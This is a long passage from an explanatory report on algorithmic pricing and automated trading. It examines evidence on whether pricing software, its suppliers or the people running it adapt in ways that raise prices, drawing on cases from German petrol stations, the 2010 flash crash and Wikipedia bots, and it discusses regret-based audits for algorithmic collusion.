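Neither program in the toaster example changes its rule or tracks its profits, so by the feedback criterion this market has no learner. Musolff credits the repricing companies with developing resets to escape the price wars that undercutting had started, and sellers then decided whether to use them. The software's suppliers and their customers therefore did the adapting. The adaptation was also rather one-sided, since a reset works only if the other seller keeps undercutting. In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle equals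 the monopoly price, but two sellers who both reset end up pricing at cost. Cycles were fairly rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

### Five large retailers and Project Nessie

Brown and MacKay recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019 for *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. They anonymize the retailers in their results. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day in the early morning, and two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the fastest retailer made about 0.8 additional changes to its price for that product over the next 72 hours, 13% more than usual. The same products cost roughly 10% more at the daily retailer than at the fastest one, and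 roughly 30% more at the weekly ones.

A fixed rule could produce all of these responses. Brown and MacKay say that firms typically update a pricing program less often than the program updates prices, but their price data don't record edits to the code. They also suggest that a slow pricing schedule may reflect a firm's organisation as much as its software, because frequent price changes can clash with marketing or make stock harder to manage.

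In 2011, two Amazon booksellers using fixed pricing rules raised the price of a book about flies to nearly $24 million. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, so each round raised both prices by about 27%.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon profited from rivals' predictable responses. According to its 2023 complaint, an Amazon algorithm code-named Project Nessie identified products for which other online shops were likely to follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price, and kept it high once the others had followed. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion, and alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off when public attention was high and later switched it on again. Amazon says that the FTC has mischaracterised the tool. It says Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices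 down to unsustainable levels, and that it dropped the tool years ago because it did not work as intended.

If the FTC is right, the rivals' software only needed to copy Amazon's price. Amazon would have done the adapting, partly through an algorithm that predicted how rivals would respond and partly through the staff who decided when to run it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence that learning software raises real prices comes from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time since 2013. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adopting pricing software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors.

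No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in the stations' behaviour. For each station, they found the week when a measure such as the number of daily price changes, or the speed of response to a rival, shifted most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if these shifts came within four weeks of each other for at least two measures. Their 2021 version used three measures and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The version accepted for publication used four, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20%, according to Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its authors. Most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when suppliers were starting to sell the software widely in Germany.

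A good manager might both adopt new software and earn higher margins for other reasons, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters may subsidise the software or train staff to use it, regardless of how good a particular station's manager is.

In the 2021 version, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. Margins showed no statistically significant change at stations that were alone in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, if both did. Clark and Ershov put the average increase in the accepted version at roughly 15%, and at almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all adopted.

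This pattern makes it unlikely that the software merely predicted demand better, since better predictions should also have helped a station with no competitors. But it doesn't show that the software learned to avoid competition, because, as Brown and MacKay point out, the results could also come from two firms committing to automatic responses.

The argument for learning rests mainly on timing. In the 2020 and 2021 versions of Assad and colleagues' paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. The researchers reason in the 2020 version that without learning, margins should have risen at once. At about the time margins rose, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers think the programs had learned that undercutting is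 less profitable when the rival follows at once.

### Who learned during that year?

A delay suggests that something was adjusting, but it may not have been the software. Managers may have needed a year to find good settings or to trust the program. The supplier may have changed the product after noticing which versions earned its customers more.

Published descriptions of pricing software disagree about whether it learns from its own interactions with the market. Clark and Ershov, relying on suppliers' promotional material, describe programs that train on past data, observe the sales that follow each price and feed the results back in. They say that many of these programs will use reinforcement learning. Werner describes petrol-pricing programs as neural networks that rely on predefined data sets instead of learning from their own interactions. If Werner's description is right, somebody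 has to retrain such a program before its responses to rivals can change.

The simulations give only limited support to the idea that each program learned by itself. A station that changed its price every ten minutes, day and night, would go through 52,560 periods in a year, about a sixteenth of the average number Calvano and colleagues' programs needed to settle. But once trained, those programs adapted to new partners much faster, so learning within a year is plausible if the supplier had trained the software well beforehand.

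Suppliers say that a large majority of customers let the pricing software run without intervention, which counts against the idea that managers kept adjusting it. However, suppliers have an obvious interest in making that claim.

The three explanations predict different things:

| Who learned | When margins would rise | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| The software at each station | A similar time after adoption in each market | Stored values that shift in response to the station's own sales |
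| The managers | Sooner where a manager has used the software elsewhere | Changes to settings, and fewer or different overrides |
| The supplier | On the same date for all its customers, whenever they adopted | A new version released shortly before the rise |

Price data alone can't do much to distinguish these explanations, because so many stations adopted at about the same time. If two stations both adopted in July 2017 and their margins rose in July 2018, the rise came a year after adoption, but it may also have come just after a software update. Late adopters would be more informative. If a pair adopted in spring 2018 and its margins rose that summer along with everyone else's, that would point to the supplier. But the data end in December 2018, leaving little time to observe such pairs.

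Records of software versions, settings and overrides would do much to show who is adapting, but an experiment would be better. A supplier could withhold updates from some randomly chosen markets, while letting the programs there keep adjusting themselves, and freeze the programs completely in others. If margins rose as usual in the markets without updates but stayed flat in the frozen ones, the programs themselves would have done the learning. The experiment would not settle the case where the supplier's central model learns automatically from all its customers at once, because the software's learning and the supplier's update then happen in the same step.

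### People who can refuse or overrule a program

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 2025) removed this uncertainty by using a program that could not change. They paired 300 participants as rival sellers of an identical product that cost nothing to make. Each seller set a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller, or were split equally if the prices matched, and none would pay more than 4. Every participant played five games against different partners, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round.

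The program was a Q-learner that had trained against other algorithms and then stopped learning. It opened at 4 and kept charging 4 as long as both sellers did. After any mismatch it charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4. A rival could not earn more by cheating than by cooperating.

One group of participants set every price themselves. Another could hand all their pricing to the program at the start of each game, and a third could ask it for recommendations they could ignore. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the group and the game. More people adopted it when they could overrule it, but adoption fell over time in both groups.

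| Group | Average market price, first game | Average market price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one did, the other seller charged 3 to take every customer, then charged 1 to end the punishment, and repeated the pattern. This earned 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, when charging 4 would have earned 120. The seller who had delegated averaged only 15 if the pattern never broke. Normann and colleagues think people were willing to give up some profit to beat their opponent. Participants who had been undercut this way had a good reason not to delegate again.

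People who received recommendations often refused to carry out the punishment. When the program recommended charging 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. This apparent generosity made the two sellers slow to charge 1 together, so the program kept recommending 1.

The program stayed the same throughout the experiment, while people changed both their prices and their willingness to use it. These changes undid the high prices that the program reliably produced against a copy of itself. The experiment was very different from running a petrol station, though. A manager whose bonus depends on profit may care less about beating the station across the road than a participant does about beating a stranger.

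In Werner's earlier experiments, which used the same frozen program, participants could not choose whether to adopt it. With two sellers, prices were similar whether a person faced the program or another person, but higher when both sellers were programs. The first result resembles the German finding that nothing changed when only one of two stations adopted pricing software. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than an all-human market. Markets with more programs could end up with higher prices than all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. Since the programs were frozen, the effect of experience must have come from the people.

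The effect of pricing software also depends on what it recommends. *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion* tested two sets of non-binding recommendations in markets with three sellers. The set with mild punishments lowered prices. The other set, which recommended a strategy that no seller could gain by abandoning, led to a wider range of outcomes, some of them more collusive.

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices, but staff can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* reports two experiments there on more than 700,000 products. In one, the company used a forecast of profit margins to identify and block overrides that were likely to do badly, which increased profits significantly. In the other, it blocked all overrides. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, because the block also stopped staff from making changes that would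 have helped.

The price a Zalando customer sees can therefore depend on a pricing algorithm, an employee, and a second algorithm that predicts whether the employee is right. A test of the pricing algorithm alone would miss the other two. But the experiments measured Zalando's own results, so they don't show whether this arrangement adapts to rivals or raises prices across the market.

### One supplier for competing firms

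Many sellers buy their pricing software from the same few companies. Harrington (2024) explains that petrol is a natural market for an outside developer because prices may change several times a day and often move in cycles, so a specialist can probably write a better rule than the station already has. Software from one such company, a2i Systems, became widespread in Germany.

A shared supplier changes what it means for rivals to adapt to each other. Suppose both toaster sellers rent the bare rule from the same company, which raises the default floor from 5 to 7 after noticing that its customers earn more with a higher floor. Both sellers' prices rise, though neither seller has responded to the other and neither program has learned anything. On the loop view, the two sellers' loops overlap, so it is doubtful whether there are still two separate things that could adapt to each other.

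Pricing software can harm consumers even when its supplier isn't trying to suppress competition. Harrington has also modelled a developer that designs software to respond to changes in demand and sells it to competing firms. In that model, outsourcing does not reduce competition, but it makes prices more sensitive to demand, which raises the industry's profits and leaves consumers worse off. The effect is larger when the firms' products are closer substitutes. Clark and Ershov worry more about a supplier that draws data from all its customers and could coordinate them like the hub of a cartel. They recommend that authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, because nobody outside the industry can tell whether neighbouring stations use the same product.

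The most prominent dispute of this kind concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, in which plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The US Department of Justice also sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, and that the software used this data to recommend prices to all of them.

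Both sets of claims have led to settlements, which are not findings that anyone broke the law. In 2025 Greystar, the largest landlord in the United States, agreed to pay $50 million to settle its part of the tenants' case. That November, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage that would bar its software from using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data once it is at least 12 months old. The company would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or brought competing landlords' rents into line.

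## Fast rules and slow human adjustment in trading and on Wikipedia

Outsiders can rarely tell who is adjusting what in petrol or rental markets. Financial markets leave better evidence because regulators can obtain records of the accounts on each side of every trade. Wikipedia makes every edit public. These records help show whether it matters if programs adapt to one another in milliseconds or people do so over days.

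### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4% on the day. They fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Drawing on the official report, they give this sequence, in New York time:

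1. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. Some of the buyers sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.
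3. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number that morning.
4. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.
5. Some individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell once the price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.
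6. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

The mutual fund company's program followed a very simple fixed rule, but its selling speed depended on how much everyone else traded. On the three previous days, an average of about 99 contracts had traded per second. At that rate, selling 9% of volume would have meant about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole sale would have taken about 2 hours and 20 minutes. On 6 May the program sold roughly 2,600 a minute, about five times as many, because volume was so much higher. Some of the extra volume was probably a reaction to the program's own sales, in which case those sales made it sell faster with no change to its parameters.

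Not everyone agrees that this program triggered the crash. The data company Nanex has argued that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately against orders already waiting. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite another study that found half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately against waiting orders.

### Did the fast traders change how they responded?

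More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini that week. Kirilenko and colleagues picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding few contracts at any time. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 189 a day, Market Makers. The 16 accounts were responsible for about a third of trading volume in the three days before the crash.

For each group, the researchers estimated an equation using data for every second of trading. In simplified form:

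change in holdings = constant + effect of earlier holdings + b₀ × price change this second + b₁ × price change one second ago + … + b₂₀ × price change 20 seconds ago

The b's show how the group responds to prices, so together they are an estimate of its policy from the outside. If the programs had adapted during the crash, the b's should have changed while prices were falling.

For the High Frequency Traders, only one of more than 20 terms differed significantly during the fall, about as many as chance would produce. Several terms differed during the recovery, but a joint test found no significant change. The same test found a clear change for the Market Makers.

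The 16 accounts normally bought when the price had risen over the last few seconds and sold when it had fallen. They also kept their holdings small, never much above 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the five-second pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In a 2014 revision of their 2010 paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The response that had done little damage on Wednesday therefore did more on Thursday, when sellers far outnumbered buyers.

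The pause also suggests that adaptation was not the cause. Nobody could have rewritten a trading program in five seconds, yet prices stopped falling. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, which gave buyers time to respond.

This evidence is limited because Kirilenko and colleagues saw completed trades but not the programs' code or unfilled orders. A program that learns over several weeks would also seem fixed over 13 minutes. The finding covers only 16 accounts, and most of the excess selling was absorbed by other traders, including many who were probably selling shares against the futures they bought.

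The Market Makers may have changed their behavior because people switched their programs off, or because the programs had built-in limits that stopped them. Either way, the change probably made little difference to the size of the crash. During the fall, traders reducing their positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than traders building up theirs bought. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500 contracts between them, so even if they had responded as usual, they could have absorbed less than 5% of that gap.

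### Knight Capital's old code

Fixed code can also do great damage without interacting with another program. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million on unintended trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the loss to one server.

Knight's routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its code still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

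In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that signal arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

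Knight's trades affected other people, since in 37 stocks the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. But the fault did not depend on how other traders responded. A single test order sent through the eighth server would probably have revealed it, whereas a test of the mutual fund company's selling program would have shown the program working as intended.

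Knight's staff had some chances to prevent or limit the loss. Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring software did not display that limit or stop any orders, and its reports lagged when trading was heavy. Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second, so every minute staff spent looking for the cause was expensive.

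### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The losses of August 2007 built up over days, and people's decisions seem to have played a much larger part in them. They fell mainly on funds that use statistical models to buy shares that look cheap and bet against shares that look expensive. Such a fund holds roughly equal amounts on both sides, so a general rise or fall in the market should barely affect it. Yet these funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, when the market as a whole moved little. They lost more on Thursday and recovered some of this on Friday. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the industry's most successful funds.

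*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund suddenly sold off its portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on loans. Other funds held similar shares because they used similar methods. The sale moved the prices of those shares against them, so they cut their own positions, which moved prices further.

Borrowing makes this kind of spiral much stronger. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $70 million, so that it holds shares worth eight times its own money. (The bets against expensive shares are left out for simplicity.)

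1. Another fund's selling lowers the value of the shares by 2%, from $80 million to $78.4 million.
2. The fund still owes $70 million, so its own money has shrunk to $8.4 million.
3. To get back to eight times its own money, it can hold only $67.2 million of shares.
4. It sells $11.2 million, or about 14% of what it holds, and the price falls again for everyone with the same shares.

Khandani and Lo make the same point with an absurd strategy. Suppose many funds buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even ones. If one large fund quickly closes its positions, all the others lose money, although no model has stopped working and the strategy never made economic sense. Khandani and Lo's explanation therefore requires only that funds hold the same positions and that some of them sell.

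They had no access to the funds' records, and they call their account tentative. Their main evidence is a simulation of a fixed rule that each day buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The simulated strategy also lost money that week, although nobody was adjusting it. A fund could therefore lose money without changing anything if others were selling. Investors who cut their risks during the month did worst, while many long-term investors made money.

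In a later paper with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to look for the origin of the losses. They identified bursts of selling on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 am, and on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 pm. They also inferred that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on 8 August, which would have made the losses worse.

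It is harder to say whether the funds were co-adapting. If a manager saw Wednesday's losses and decided to hold less, that was retuning, because the manager changed a setting in response to how other funds were behaving. When several managers retune in response to one another's selling, it fits the definition of co-adaptation. But Khandani and Lo also mention stop-loss policies that funds had in place beforehand. A manager who carried out such a policy was following a fixed rule, even if it took a meeting to do so. Both probably happened, and price data cannot show in what proportion.

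The managers may not have known they were responding to one another. In their first paper, Khandani and Lo wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened, but by the later paper they thought even those directly involved may not have understood the wider situation. A manager who sees only falling prices may conclude that the model has failed and sell.

Losses could also spread because the industry had become more tightly connected. Khandani and Lo found that the correlation between the returns of funds that mix several strategies and those of funds that bet for and against shares was 69 percentage points stronger from 2001 to mid-2007 than from 1994 to 2000. A mixed fund that loses money on mortgages can sell shares to cover the loss, which can spread losses to funds that own no mortgages.

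### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's bots are programs that correct spelling, undo vandalism, add links and do other repetitive work. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They counted *reverts*, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the article. Over the decade, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, compared with 3 times for the average human editor. The average for bots was 24 on the German Wikipedia and 185 on the Portuguese one.

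Bots make far more edits than people, which makes the comparison between them less striking than it seems. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. But pairs of bots tended to revert each other back and forth, sometimes for years, with reverts typically about a month apart. Among people, one editor more often did most of the reverting. The share of bot pairs with reverts in both directions did not fall over time, which the researchers took as a sign that the bots' owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts.

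Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the analysis in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and reached a very different conclusion. They sorted the reverts by type, using the notes that editors leave with each edit, and examined individual cases closely. They found that the overwhelming majority of the reverts were routine, productive work, some of it collaborative.

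Their opening example is Addbot, which reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots on the English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013. Wikipedia had just moved the links between its language editions into a central database, Wikidata, so the old links in each article were no longer needed. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, applied for permission to remove them, and a committee of volunteers approved the plan after two days of discussion. Addbot finished the job without serious objections. The 2017 study's method would have counted each of these reverts as conflict, although they happened after the years it covered.

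Even reverts that go back and forth can be harmless. Suppose editors rename a French article and later change the name back. One bot updates the link on the English page after the first change, and another updates it after the second. The second update restores the earlier version, so it counts as a revert, even though both bots did what their operators wanted. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement involved bots maintaining links between languages.

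A study that counts reverts analyzes pairs of bots. Geiger and Halfaker also include the operators, the approval committee and the administrators who can block a bot, which changes how a revert is interpreted. Two operators may disagree about whether an image belongs in an article, or they may agree on the goal but disagree about how to format a copyright notice. Both disagreements produce the same database entries, so a researcher has to find out what the operators were trying to do to tell them apart.

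On Wikipedia, the bots followed hand-written rules, and people adapted by changing those rules, the permissions and eventually the whole system of links. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe the conflict they observed ended with the move to Wikidata.

The correction doesn't mean that an investigator always needs to know what people intended. A revert is only a possible sign of harm, whereas an investor whose shares sold for 60% less than they were worth a few minutes earlier has lost money whatever the programmers wanted. Nor does it mean that bots never conflict, as Geiger and Halfaker accept. (Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so he had some interest in how well its system worked.)

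Wikipedia's policy also limits how fast bots may edit, usually to one edit every ten seconds. A faulty bot that respects this limit makes at most 360 edits in an hour, whereas Knight's faulty server caused more than 360 trades every second. An administrator can also block the bot at any point.

### Did any of these cases need both speed and adaptation?

The flash crash depended on speed, and the best evidence suggests that its fastest traders kept responding as they had on the days before. The losses of August 2007 depended on funds reacting to one another's selling, but not on fast computers. Khandani and Lo compare them to the losses of bond funds in August 1998 and of Dutch tulip investors in 1637.

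August 2007 still comes closest to needing both fast rules and slow human adjustment. Khandani and Lo think the firms that began withdrawing money on 8 August may have included high-frequency funds. If so, people changed how much fast programs could trade, and this made a slow crisis worse. But the withdrawal cannot have started the losses, which had already begun. Nobody has shown that any of these events required a program that changed its own parameters.

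A case that did need both might look like August 2007, but unfold in a few minutes. Each program would learn from its losses to trade less or sell sooner, and the others would learn to do the same from its selling before anyone could step in. Jonathan Hall warned of something close to this in November 2026, when he said that autonomous trading agents might amplify market swings.

Many traders do not expect such agents soon. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported the same month that traders thought the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so. Their view is also about agents that would replace them, so it is weak evidence of how often firms let the models in their existing systems update without a person's approval.

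If such an event happened, an investigator could start by using Kirilenko and colleagues' equation to look for a fast program whose response to prices changed during the fall. That program might have been learning, but the investigator would also need the firm's records to rule out a change by its staff or a limit already in the code.

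## Can the risk be found by testing one algorithm alone?

An investigator can ask for everyone's records after a crash, but a competition authority that wants to prevent high prices would prefer a simpler check, such as a pass-or-fail test of each seller's program alone. An auditor testing a single program should be able to find some sign of co-adaptation if it is a property of algorithms, but may miss it if it belongs to the loops of people and software around the programs.

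### Auditing one seller's prices for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a detailed test of this kind, which uses the record a pricing program creates while selling to real customers. They doubt that an authority would learn much from reading a neural network's code. They also see limits in feeding the program simulated prices, because testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs, and a firm could hide collusion from them much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

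From this record the auditor estimates the seller's *regret*, the profit it lost compared with other prices it could have charged. *Calibrated regret*, which the discussion of no-regret learners called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

calibrated regret = the highest possible average of (profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price)

The calculation keeps the rival's prices as recorded. Suppose each toaster costs the seller 4, one customer a round buys the cheaper toaster, and equal prices split the sale. In five rounds both sellers charged 9, and in five others the seller charged 6 and the rival 7. Replacing 9 with 8 would have raised the seller's profit from 2.50 to 4 in each of the five rounds where it charged 9. Replacing 6 with another price would not have raised its profit. The calibrated regret is therefore 5 × 1.50 ÷ 10 =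 0.75 a round.

A test using the weaker no-regret standard would not detect the high price of 9. The best single price here is 7, which would have earned 2.25 a round, the same amount the seller earned.

A real auditor does not know what the other prices would have sold, and has to estimate it:

1. The seller logs every price, the number of sales, and the probabilities from which its program drew the price.
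2. The auditor divides each sale by the probability of the price charged. If the program had a 10% chance of charging 8 and sold a toaster at that price, the sale counts as ten, and rounds at other prices count as zero for 8. Over many rounds the average comes out right.
3. The auditor finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains. If the seller's cost is unknown, the auditor uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret.
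4. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target regret.

The amount of data needed is the main practical problem. Hartline and colleagues guarantee a reliable result after

2 × ln(2k² ÷ q) × (k × top price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ m + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, q the permitted chance of error, r the target regret and m the smallest probability the program gives any price. With six prices up to 10, a q of 5%, a target of 0.5 and an m of 5%, that is about 92 million rounds, or 350 years at one price every two minutes. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates the result with the same scaling, in which halving the target quadruples the data.

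This is a worst-case guarantee, and less data may be enough. But a program that does not already experiment would also have to pick its price at random in 30% of rounds to give each of the six prices a 5% chance. Lowering this minimum chance, m, to 1% cuts the share of random rounds to 6% but multiplies the data needed by 23.

### Who can pass the audit

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, no longer require the seller to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it tried, or to every customer if it tried none lower. They call the regret calculated this way *pessimistic* regret, and they think the seller should have to show that its prices are competitive.

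As a result, a harmless fixed rule can fail the audit. Suppose two bare rules have undercut each other down to 5 and split the sales, so each earns 0.50 a round. Neither has recently tried 10, so the auditor assumes that each would sell just as many toasters at 10 and earn 3. Both fail, with a regret of 2.50, although they charge the lowest price they can. A learner that keeps experimenting could show that customers leave when it charges more. The audit therefore checks whether a seller has shown that its prices are good replies to the market, which may be harder for a harmless fixed rule than for a learner.

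Uncertainty about costs causes the opposite error, passing a seller that should fail. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers for a million rounds, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would fail a test with a threshold of 0.006. But if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. The authority would have to look beyond the price record to find out what toasters cost the seller.

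Even a correct pass applies only to what happened during the audit. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that secretly tosses a coin before the first round to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. The seller passes if the competitive program runs. Hartline and colleagues prove that no auditor can work out the whole algorithm's average regret from such a record. A Q-learning program's random early experiments can act much like that coin toss.

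The audit also has to cover every seller. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the learner could pass even though prices are high, and an auditor would find the problem only by testing the rival that never responds. The auditor can test one seller at a time, but both must pass before it can conclude that prices are close to competitive.

### Learners that become coupled

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain how two programs can end up cooperating when neither remembers past moves or can punish the other. In their main example, Alice and Bob each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.8 and the two split it equally. If both invest, each ends with $3.60. If only one invests, the investor ends with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. If neither invests, each has $2. Each player earns 20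 cents more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

Two Q-learning programs nevertheless spend much of their time investing:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing reflects the good result of investing together.
2. Random experiments show that keeping the money pays slightly more, and one program switches.
3. The other now does badly by investing, so it soon switches too.
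4. Both now earn only $2, and their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly because they update them in almost every round.
5. They rarely try investing, so that estimate stays high. Before long both go back to investing, at nearly the same time.

Neither program learns how little it earns by investing alone, because the two change their actions together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. When the programs start with identical estimates, they would have to act at random about two-thirds of the time to rule it out, but researchers typically set that rate at 10% or less. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends the analysis to programs that explore at different rates, and models the time they spend cooperating as a function of both rates.

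An auditor who tested Alice's program against an opponent with a fixed strategy would see it settle on keeping the money. A certificate based on that test would be little evidence of how the program behaves with Bob's.

However, a single program can prevent coupling in games like this one by updating its estimates for all actions at the same speed. It then learns the action that is always best, whatever learning method the others use, provided that they keep trying every action. An authority could check the code for this property, which would help with certifying programs one at a time.

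The guarantee is weaker for pricing, where the best price usually depends on the rival's. Banchio and Mantegazza's result for such games requires every seller to use a program of this kind, and it applies to programs that do not condition on past prices. Asker and colleagues' synchronous programs still charged high prices when they had a memory and gave weight to future profit.

Synchronous updating also requires information that sellers may lack. Google's display advertising auctions help by reporting to bidders the minimum bid that would have won. The same code could therefore be safe in a marketplace that supplies such information but prone to coupling in one that does not.

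### Programs that collude only with a familiar partner

A frozen program's profits can depend on which program it faces, even though freezing should make it easier to certify by preventing changes after the test. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. With their training partners, the programs averaged profit gains of 70% to 87%, depending on costs. The researchers then froze the programs and matched each with one from another pair, trained in the same market with different random numbers. The average gain fell to about zero and stayed there however long the programs ran.

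The fall was larger than in Calvano and colleagues' similar test. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to *overfitting*, which means each program had learned responses that worked only with its partner's. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish price cuts differently. One pair returned to the high price from any starting point, while another could get stuck elsewhere.

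When the programs could update their tables again, without random experiments, they took a long time to restore a fairly high level of collusion with their new partners. So the same program could fail a test with its old partner, pass one with a new partner, and later fail with that new partner too. A useful certificate would have to include which partners were used in the test and whether learning was switched on. The certificate would be least reassuring if a supplier trained two programs together and then sold them to competing shops.

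Eschenbaum and colleagues got more consistent results from simpler programs that saw only their own last price. In some markets, mainly those with higher costs, these programs' high prices survived a change of partner. A test with unfamiliar partners would detect such programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) adopts this kind of test for frozen programs, and likens the usual practice of testing with the training partner to judging a model on its training data.

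An auditor with access to both firms doesn't have to guess which program the partner will be. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, work out what each frozen program would charge after every combination of last prices, then draw a graph with an arrow from each combination to the next. With six toaster prices, the graph would have 36 points. In their tests on Q-learning programs, two features were strongly correlated with collusive profits: how many arrows lead into the combination where prices settle, and how far routes through the graph pass through a single point. But the graph describes a pair of programs, so it goes out of date when either firm changes its program.

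### Inspecting the controls instead of the code

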